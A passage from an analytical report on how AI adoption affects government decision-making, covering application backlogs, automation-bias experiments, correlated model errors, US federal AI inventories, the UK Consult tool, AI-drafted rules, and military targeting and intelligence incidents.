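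When files are waiting in a queue, more capacity makes decisions faster as long as demand doesn't rise. But demand may rise, because applicants have AI too. Suppose an office receives and resolves 100 files a week. AI lets it resolve 150, but also makes submissions easier to write, and the office now receives 180. The backlog grows by 30 files a week and reaches 1,560 after a year. That is more than ten weeks' work, so someone who applies then waits over ten weeks before anyone opens their file. To keep up, the office would have needed to increase its capacity by 80% instead of 50%.

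Some of the new submissions may be welcome, such as those from people who were entitled to a benefit but could not have written the application themselves. This makes the surge hard to manage, because charging fees, limiting how often people may apply, or using AI to reject weak submissions would also keep out some people with a good case. If submissions had risen only to 120, the office would have had capacity to spare.

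Science funders already worry about a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and that peer review will need new approaches to keep working.

### What scientists report

The best data on how bottlenecks move also come from science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), 24% named physical experiments and data collection as their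 main constraint, rising to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

This is roughly what the formula and the backlog example predict. AI speeds up reading, coding and data analysis, and ideas then wait to be tested in the laboratory. More than 80% of the scientists also thought their output had risen over the past three years, so output and backlog can grow together, as in the imaginary office.

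Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields can propose and test an idea entirely on a computer. A biologist with a predicted protein still has to make it and test it in a living system. Public offices probably differ in a similar way. A tax office can recalculate a return in seconds, while an environmental agency may have to wait until summer to find out how a pesticide affects bees.

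Checking AI outputs takes up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the medicines regulator's staff spent a quarter of their 54 saved days on checking, the decision would take about 60 days rather than 46.

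All these figures are self-reported, and the scientists may have misjudged how long a task would have taken without AI. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy users of AI. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the backlogs. It also didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, so a longer list could mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or that AI has made it easy to write down mediocre ones. Codreanu suspected that many of the untested hypotheses were worth considering.

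Usage logs depend less on memory than self-reports do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. The logs support the idea that scientists use AI mostly for their equivalents of analysis and drafting, but they don't record how long the scientists' experiments took.

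The later stages of a government decision may be even harder to speed up than those of research, because scientists rarely need a minister's signature or a public consultation.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Time spent checking is useful only if the checkers find the mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when an official accepts the AI's wrong estimate of the number of strokes. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as a second drug that makes the first more dangerous.

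Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of checking. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required applying the rules printed on the same screen, they caught only 31%.

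An official reviewing a legal justification mostly needs to find errors of that last kind. Beck and colleagues also found that participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, while a bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. People rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right ones, apparently because it meant more work. But the participants were online workers earning a couple of pounds, and professionals might do better. The experiment also did not test whether people would have trusted a human colleague just as much.

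Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did test that, with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which of the five answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an AI. The score was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

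In a study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers marked work after seeing a score labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI. When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The regression estimate of the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Wrong scores from colleagues also pulled teachers away from the fair mark, so the teachers were not simply deferring to AI. If officials behave the same way, a wrongful refusal by an AI may survive review more easily than a wrongful approval.

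*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An AI that is wrong on 30% of cases is a poor one, so the result shows how people respond to bad advice rather than how often real systems mislead them.

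*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a more encouraging trial, in which general cardiologists used a real medical model called AMIE. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up). They caught most of these, and made fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. People can over-rely on AI and still make better decisions than they would alone, if it is right often enough.

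These doctors were looking closely at individual patients. The minister with 400 files a year has less time for each file than they had for each patient. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that someone may remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine.

One remedy is to have people reach their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found this reduces over-reliance, but it also takes time. If the official with 40 files a year did a full 60-day analysis of one file in ten without AI, the average time per file would rise from 6 days to 12. The official could then finish 20 files a year instead of 40, which is still five times as many as before AI.

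### Ten offices using one model

Offices that each check their own work carefully can still make the same mistake if they all use the same model. Suppose ten national regulators receive the same safety report about a new AI system, and any one of them can stop its release. Each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all accept the same model's answer, and the model also has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 10%.

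Real officials would do some checking. Suppose that when the model misses the flaw, each regulator's staff have a 31% chance of catching it, the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught the hard errors. Each regulator then misses the flaw only 6.9% of the time, less often than before, but the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.24%, or one in 400. That is far higher than the earlier figure of one in ten billion, although that figure was too low because human experts read the same journals and were never fully independent either.

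Statisticians express the same idea as an effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.70 between AI agents running on the same model. Ten of them were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, and in the experiment forty agents did no better than five. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while one agent on its own managed 70.2%. Begin and colleagues mostly used a small open model, on quiz questions built around popular misconceptions, so the exact figures may not carry over to the models and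 questions that governments deal with.

Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might expect. When Begin and colleagues compared different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. People would probably exceed one third as well, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is more worrying that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

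*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone, so any two cautious forecasters will seem to err together when something surprising happens.

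The one advantage of a shared model is that every office can correct for a flaw in it once somebody finds it. But finding the flaw is easier for an office that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose ten regulators all accept the answer of a model that has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in what they are reviewing. Adding ten more regulators that accept the same answer leaves that chance at 10%, while adding one that does its own independent analysis, and is no better than the model, cuts it to 1%.

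## AI in policymaking and public administration

Civilian agencies in the US federal government have to report what they use AI for, which makes them one of the best places to see how much governments use it. They listed 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, including tools that help process benefits, support medical care and sort threats reported to the FBI.

These figures come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. It compares three years of agencies' lists and draws on federal job listings back to 2016, official memos, and interviews with 11 current and former employees of eight agencies.

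The lists are rough. Agencies fill them in themselves, and some counted a statistical programming language such as R as a use of AI while others did not. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt. Clearer instructions probably explain part of the growth, though Brookings thinks much of it is real.

AI use is also very uneven across agencies. Five agencies (the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) account for just over half of the uses listed in 2025. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies five.

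The newest official inventory came out on 14 April 2026, a day before the Brookings study. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%. They seem to use different totals for 2024. The official comparison uses 1,757, but PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a consolidated total of 2,133 for that year, which would make the growth 69%.

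The inventory measures adoption much better than diffusion, because an entry can be anything from a chatbot that a few lawyers are trying out to a system that handles thousands of claims. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached the pilot stage or gone further. The illustrative calculation earlier assumed that 20% of government offices had reorganised their work around AI by the end of 2026. The inventory can't confirm or rule out that figure, but it may be too high for the United States, since so many uses are still at an early stage.

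### Hiring and buying

The Brookings study shows how often federal agencies tried to hire people with AI skills, but not what share of their staff have them. Just under 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs they advertised from 2016 to early 2026 mentioned AI. The share reached about 8% in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. Hiring then fell, and from the start of 2025 agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists from the hiring drive were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting the workforce, though nobody knows how many left.

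Buying AI is slow too. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an official requesting funds in April 2026 had to guess what AI would be able to do from October 2027. Security approvals are designed for software that rarely changes, and a major update can trigger a new assessment. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may wait six to nine months for permission. Agencies also depend heavily on outside contractors, which helped build 72% of the fully deployed AI uses whose origin is known.

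### Sorting consultation responses in Britain

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Reading the responses and recording the themes each one raises can take months and cost up to £100,000. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work.

1. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a long list of themes, such as "the change would hurt carers".
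2. The officials running the consultation add, edit or remove themes and sign off the list.
3. A language model tags each answer with one or more of the approved themes.
4. Officials check tags, see how often each theme appears, and read the original answers behind it.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which 125 people checked Consult's tags on 87,738 answers to a consultation about disability benefits. In the main phase, one person checked each answer and left the tags unchanged 73% of the time. In an earlier phase, two people checked each answer separately, and their tags were identical 65% of the time.

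The team also calculated an F1 score, which measures how much two sets of tags overlap, from 0 to 1. If Consult picks two themes and the reviewer keeps both but adds a third, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concluded that Consult's tagging was at least as good as a human process.

That comparison is biased in the tool's favour, because every reviewer saw Consult's tags before deciding. A reviewer who changes nothing agrees with Consult perfectly, and if two reviewers each make a few different changes, they differ more from each other than either does from Consult. The result does rule out many obvious mistakes by Consult, since both reviewers would have corrected those in the same way and agreed with each other more than with the tool. But it can't show whether the reviewers would have chosen the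 same themes without seeing Consult's tags.

A blind test avoids this problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, covers a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. The evaluation compared the tool's output with analysis that people had done independently, tested the tool in a live consultation, and concluded that it was accurate.

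For policy, the ranking of the themes may matter more than any single tag. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the ranking, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two places.

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits it with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was their total working time, they had about a second and a half per response, too little to read them all. The Independent Water Commission, which ran the review, said it compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. Its staff also read stakeholders' responses in detail.

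The government announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. The F1 scores were closer. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

Although Consult works quickly, its adoption has been slow. As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing it on a small number of live consultations, could not take on new ones, and planned a wider roll-out in 2027.

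### Drafting rules in the US Department of Transportation

Using AI to sort responses helps officials learn what the public thinks. The US Department of Transportation went further and planned to have AI write rules. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using internal records and interviews with six staff members.

Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, told colleagues that Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, whereas complex rules can take months or years to write. He said the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough."

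At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing. He typed in a topic an audience member suggested, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. The presenter was not very worried about invented facts, because he expected staff to catch them. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time of ProPublica's report.

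Nobody has published measurements of these drafts' quality or the time they save. Even if the department meets the 30-day target, the draft still has to pass White House review and go through public comment, and opponents can sue.

AI-written rules may be especially vulnerable to lawsuits. American agencies must show that they reached a rule by reasoned decision-making, and former officials warn that courts may overturn rules if nobody can explain how an AI reached its conclusions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But opponents would first have to know that an agency used AI. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't disclose which rules AI helped to write and that readers often can't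 tell.

The Treasury has also reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used a system called SweetREX in regulatory work. The Center for Progressive Reform sees a conflict here between rulemaking law, which is meant to ensure transparency, and procurement law, which favours quick commercial purchases that often involve no thorough audit.

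### Legislation in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official target. It wants AI agents to transform half of the federal government's operations, services and tasks within two years. An August workshop for more than 100 officials extended the project to strategy and policy (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents, and 17 partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, joined it (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026).

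The same month, Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said that the government was developing a system for "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The plan shows how far a government is willing to go in using AI to make laws, but the system is still in development, so it provides no evidence yet on whether AI helps to write better ones.

A new UAE decree-law requires people to review decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, and forbids AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). How much the law restrains the project will depend on how carefully people review what AI produces.

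### When the public uses AI too

The public is using AI to write more submissions to governments, which are using AI to read them faster. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) covers 12 government services where officials or reputable outside sources have linked a surge in submissions to AI.

- Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in the year before, and largely blame AI-written claims.
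- In US federal courts, cases brought by people without a lawyer have made up a much larger share of the total since 2022, and have also become longer.
- Applications to a dozen research funders have risen by 57% since 2022, according to Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*.
- Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes this to ordinary people who finally had help with the forms, rather than to fraud.

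These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, since complaints and lawsuits also increase for other reasons, such as benefit cuts. The 12 services are on the list because somebody had already blamed AI, so they can't show how common such surges are.

An unusually high number of public comments on a proposed US rule can have causes other than AI. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), by two former federal officials, found that comments on a single proposal rarely reach 100,000. Journalists reported 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants, but the true number was about 164,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone attaching a file could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, the count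 rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Both recent proposals that did pass 100,000 comments were also highly controversial politically, which would attract many comments even without AI.

A campaigner can now use AI to write ten thousand letters that make the same argument in different words, which are harder to spot than ten thousand copies. American law gives some protection against such campaigns, because agencies have to consider the arguments in the comments, not how many people made them. In principle, ten thousand letters with the same argument need only one answer, though a person or a program still has to find the one letter that contains a new argument. Consult's users may be more exposed, because they pay attention to how often each theme appears.

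AI may also help with this problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the objection they raise and then show how they answered each group. Agencies could count form letters as a sign of public feeling without treating each one as independent evidence, and flag near-duplicates from a single source.

### The adoption gap

The adoption gap is the lag between one group's use of AI and another's, especially between companies and the governments that oversee them. Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government was falling further behind. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did.

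She expected the gap to grow for three reasons. The shortage of technical staff, the old computer systems and the slow procurement would not go away by themselves. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use the next model. And a constant delay matters more as progress speeds up. A ministry that always uses two-year-old AI loses little if models improve slowly, but it falls much further behind if two years bring as much progress as the previous five did. She acknowledged that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

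Vaintrob wanted governments to adopt AI faster, but she warned that fast adoption could let whoever controls the AI systems influence the government through them, or lead agencies to use unsafe ones. She recommended measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and fixing government data. In case adoption stayed slow anyway, she described two scenarios that planners should prepare for.

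In the first scenario, state capacity collapses. The government never adopts enough AI to keep up, and becomes largely ineffective just as AI creates problems the government needs to solve. A plan that relies on a federal agency to inspect dangerous models would then fail, because the agency couldn't do the inspections. To prepare, people could build independent auditors, set up institutions in other countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and work directly with AI companies on safety.

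In a second scenario, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis and then rushes. Agencies skip tests, buy whatever is available, and have little bargaining power with the few companies that sell the best systems. Preparing for this requires teams of experts who can join the government at short notice, tools that have already been tested, and safeguards simple enough that people will still use them in an emergency.

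Vaintrob thought that either scenario might make much of the current work on AI risk irrelevant, and that few people would prepare for them by default.

### What has happened since

Twenty months later, both scenarios have partly come true. Adoption did become a national priority. The Trump administration published an AI action plan in July 2025, and the number of listed uses of AI grew by at least 69% in a year. This counts against the idea that government would not change.

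Government expertise in AI did not keep up with its use. AI hiring fell, and the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The department was planning to draft rules much faster using AI while losing people who could judge the drafts.

Agencies seem to be rushing to adopt AI even without a crisis. They have to describe their safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. The safeguards may exist but be undocumented, though Vaintrob had warned that understaffed agencies would drop safety measures they found too burdensome.

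Each scenario can also make the other more likely, so it is risky to prepare for only one. An agency that has lost its experts has more reason to automate in a hurry, and if the automation goes badly, the agency loses more capacity. Some preparations help in both cases. An independent organisation that can test AI systems could stand in for a weak regulator, or lend its staff to one that suddenly needs them.

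A collapse still seems a long way off. Marcum and Haddad published their warning about the comment counter in July 2026, and civil servants had fixed the counter by early September. The repair was small, but a government close to collapse probably wouldn't have made it.

It is harder to tell whether the gap in AI use between companies and agencies has widened, because nobody measures both in the same way. The most important comparison is between agencies and the AI companies, and nothing in the federal inventory suggests a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic.

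### Whether officials lose their judgement

Closing the gap would carry a risk of its own, because officials who depend on AI may get worse at judging policy. One employee who saw the demonstration at the Department of Transportation thought that rule writers would end up proofreading what the machine wrote. Speakers at a 2025 event covered by Government Executive (2025) worried that staff would trust an answer because it sounded confident. The experiments on checking described earlier suggest that they are right to worry, since reviewers miss most errors that require applying a rule. Over time, a junior official who has never read 500 consultation responses may not recognise a bad list of themes. (Replacing staff also removes people who could refuse an improper order, which matters most in the armed forces.)

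Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that even if officials kept all their skills, agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. For example, an agency that has already decided to abolish a safety rule could have AI write a long and impressive analysis to support that decision. Nick Caputo, whose more optimistic essay Broughel was answering, agreed that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways.

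A common argument for using AI in government is that it takes over routine work and leaves more time for judgement. Scottish officials who tested Consult, an AI tool for analysing consultation responses, told the UK government that it had saved them a lot of time and let them move on to considering what should happen next. They also thought it made the analysis more consistent because individual analysts' preconceptions no longer affected how responses were read. But a bias in Consult could recur in every consultation that uses it.

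The reply is convincing only if officials spend the saved time on judgement and can still do the work themselves. A department could protect both by having staff tag 500 responses on their own before looking at Consult's tags. At a minute each, this would take one person a little over eight hours. Junior officials would learn what the public had written, and the department would get the blind comparison that the evaluation on disability benefits lacked. A similarly quick exercise is harder to find for drafting rules, because writing even one properly can take months.

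### Executives, parliaments and courts

The executive branch uses most of the AI in these cases. It can adopt AI more easily than the other branches because a president or cabinet can order every ministry to use it. No single person can give that order to a parliament or the courts, since members of parliament answer to voters and judges have to be independent.

Figures on parliaments' own use of AI are hard to find, but Australian parliamentary inquiries now receive submissions written by AI, which may contain errors that enter the official record. According to Chen, the president of the Australian Senate, Sue Lines, said in September 2026 that committees test what they receive but that the people who submit it are responsible for its accuracy. The project in the Emirates suggests that AI might also shift the balance between cabinets and legislatures. The cabinet there is building an AI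 system for legislation, and a cabinet that can draft and compare laws in hours has an advantage over any legislature that still needs weeks to study them.

Courts have more work because of AI and have been slow to set rules for it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the effort to write such rules for American courts has stalled over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI, and that officials may shelve it. Courts have good reason to be cautious, since a person who loses a case is entitled to reasons that a judge actually holds.

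If the executive branch keeps adopting AI faster than legislatures and courts do, those branches could lose power without anyone changing the constitution. Vaintrob expected this to happen partly by accident, as the bodies that can handle more work take on more responsibility. Suppose a department issues 40 rules a year instead of ten. If opponents can prepare only ten lawsuits, 30 rules take effect unchallenged, even if some are unlawful. AI might help opponents prepare more lawsuits, but judges would then have to hear up to 40 cases. A judge can sometimes block a rule within days by emergency order, so courts could still stop the most alarming rules if someone notices them among the 40.

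## AI in intelligence analysis and military command

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are missing from the federal inventory, may use AI more than any civilian ministry. They seldom wait for a public consultation or a court ruling before acting, so faster analysis can lead to action within hours.

### How a report reaches a leader

Suppose American intelligence records a phone call in which a shipping agent mentions metal tubes aboard a freighter bound for Iran. Agencies record more calls than their linguists can listen to, so without AI this one might have waited for days. Speech recognition software now transcribes it, and a language model translates the transcript in seconds. But if the agent used a word that can mean "tube" or "pipe", the model has to pick one, and people who read the translation may never learn that the original was ambiguous.

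Software then ranks the call against everything else that arrived that day and puts it near the top, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium contain tubes. An analyst asks a chatbot what such tubes are for, and the answer mentions centrifuges. The analyst also checks satellite pictures of the ship, on which another model has marked some long crates, and drafts a report with AI's help. Staff cut the report to a paragraph for the president's briefing, and "may be centrifuge parts" can easily become "centrifuge parts". The president decides whether to have the ship boarded.

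By now the president seems to have several pieces of evidence, but the ranking and the chatbot's answer both depend on the translation of one word. Analysts made mistakes like this long before AI, but a linguist who translated the call might remember which word was doubtful, and colleagues could ask them.

These tools, usually called AI decision support systems, turn large amounts of data into recommendations for people at every level of command. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think tank memo, warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control.

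### How many people use the tools

The Pentagon's best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that Maven had more than 20,000 users, over twice as many as in January. A month later he said that his agency had begun to send out some reports that no human had worked on, and that it labelled them as such.

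General chatbots have spread much further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). That count may include people who used it only once, such as a sergeant who wanted help with a leave form, as well as analysts who rely on it all day.

The best-known claim about staff savings comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. It reported that about 20 people in an army corps, using Maven in exercises, had matched a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if a real war required five times as many people as the exercises, the cut would be 95%.

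The Pentagon wants to go further. Its Super Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, aims to enable an "SI-First" military, according to a Pentagon text that Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI systems, including those that exist today.

### The war with Iran

In early 2026 the United States attacked Iran in Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Project Maven says it has since raised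 the pace to 5,000 targets in a day.

The time available to check each target at this pace depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not published. If 50 officers each spent 12 hours of the first day reviewing targets, they would have had 36 minutes for each of the 1,000. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have about seven. They could have spent longer on the difficult ones, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war.

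One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the likely cause was outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role remains unclear. Outdated data also misled human planners in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because maps and databases showed it at its former address. But when a system produces targets faster, people have less time to notice that an entry is old. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

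The second case comes entirely from the press. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN in September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials found that the report was wrong. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war."

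According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN did not report what the ship was really carrying, how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without asking where the data came from. She thought AI made it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

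The incident can be taken as evidence that human control worked, because people stopped the operation. But it could also suggest that human control was weak, since the mistake had already passed through an analyst, the readers of the report and the commanders who sent the aircraft. All of them were "in the loop", the usual phrase for humans who must approve what a machine proposes.

Press reports also link Claude to the raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions these reports but doesn't describe Claude's role, which could have been anything from summarising documents to choosing the route. The Iran campaign is better documented.

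### Better warning and less time for doubt

Faster analysis can give leaders more time. If the imaginary freighter will reach port in six days, and translation and analysis take four, the president has two days to decide. If AI cuts that work to four hours, the president has almost six days. In the extra time, a diplomat could ask the ship's home government about the cargo, and a second team could translate the call again.

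But this only helps if the president waits. If an invoice turns up on the third day showing that the tubes are for an oil well, a four-day analysis would include it. After a four-hour analysis, the navy may board the ship on the second day, before anyone has seen the invoice. Slow analysis gave contrary evidence time to arrive, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

Leaders may also feel that they can't wait. A rival with similar tools can spot American warships moving within an hour and send its own, so each side has a reason to act before the other understands what is happening. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes how human operators can keep the authority to decide but have less time to reflect because of the tempo. Their decision then depends partly on what the AI ranks first and how it frames it.

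More analysis also means more false alarms. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and an AI that checks every ship detects the parts 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other ships. It will flag about 100 ships wrongly for every one it flags correctly. An agency that could only check 100 ships a year would have had about one false alarm a year, and would probably have missed the ship carrying nuclear parts. The AI is still useful if officials treat each flag as a reason to look more closely, but it becomes dangerous if they read "99% accurate" as a 99% chance that a flagged ship is carrying nuclear parts, when the real chance is about 1%.

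Leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might have days or weeks to deliberate, but they may have only minutes if they plan to launch before incoming missiles land, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out. In 1983 a computer reported an American missile launch to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged it a false alarm and decided not to alert his superiors. An AI that compared more sensors might have found the fault for him, or it might have presented the false launch so convincingly that he reported it.

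In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discussed whether better data and decision support would reduce nuclear risk or make escalation faster and more opaque. The answer probably depends on what sets the deadline for a decision. A missile's flight time is fixed, so confirming a launch in one minute instead of five gives the president four more minutes to decide. But commanders partly choose the deadline for boarding a ship, so they can set an earlier one and waste the time that AI saves.

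### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave under such deadlines. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

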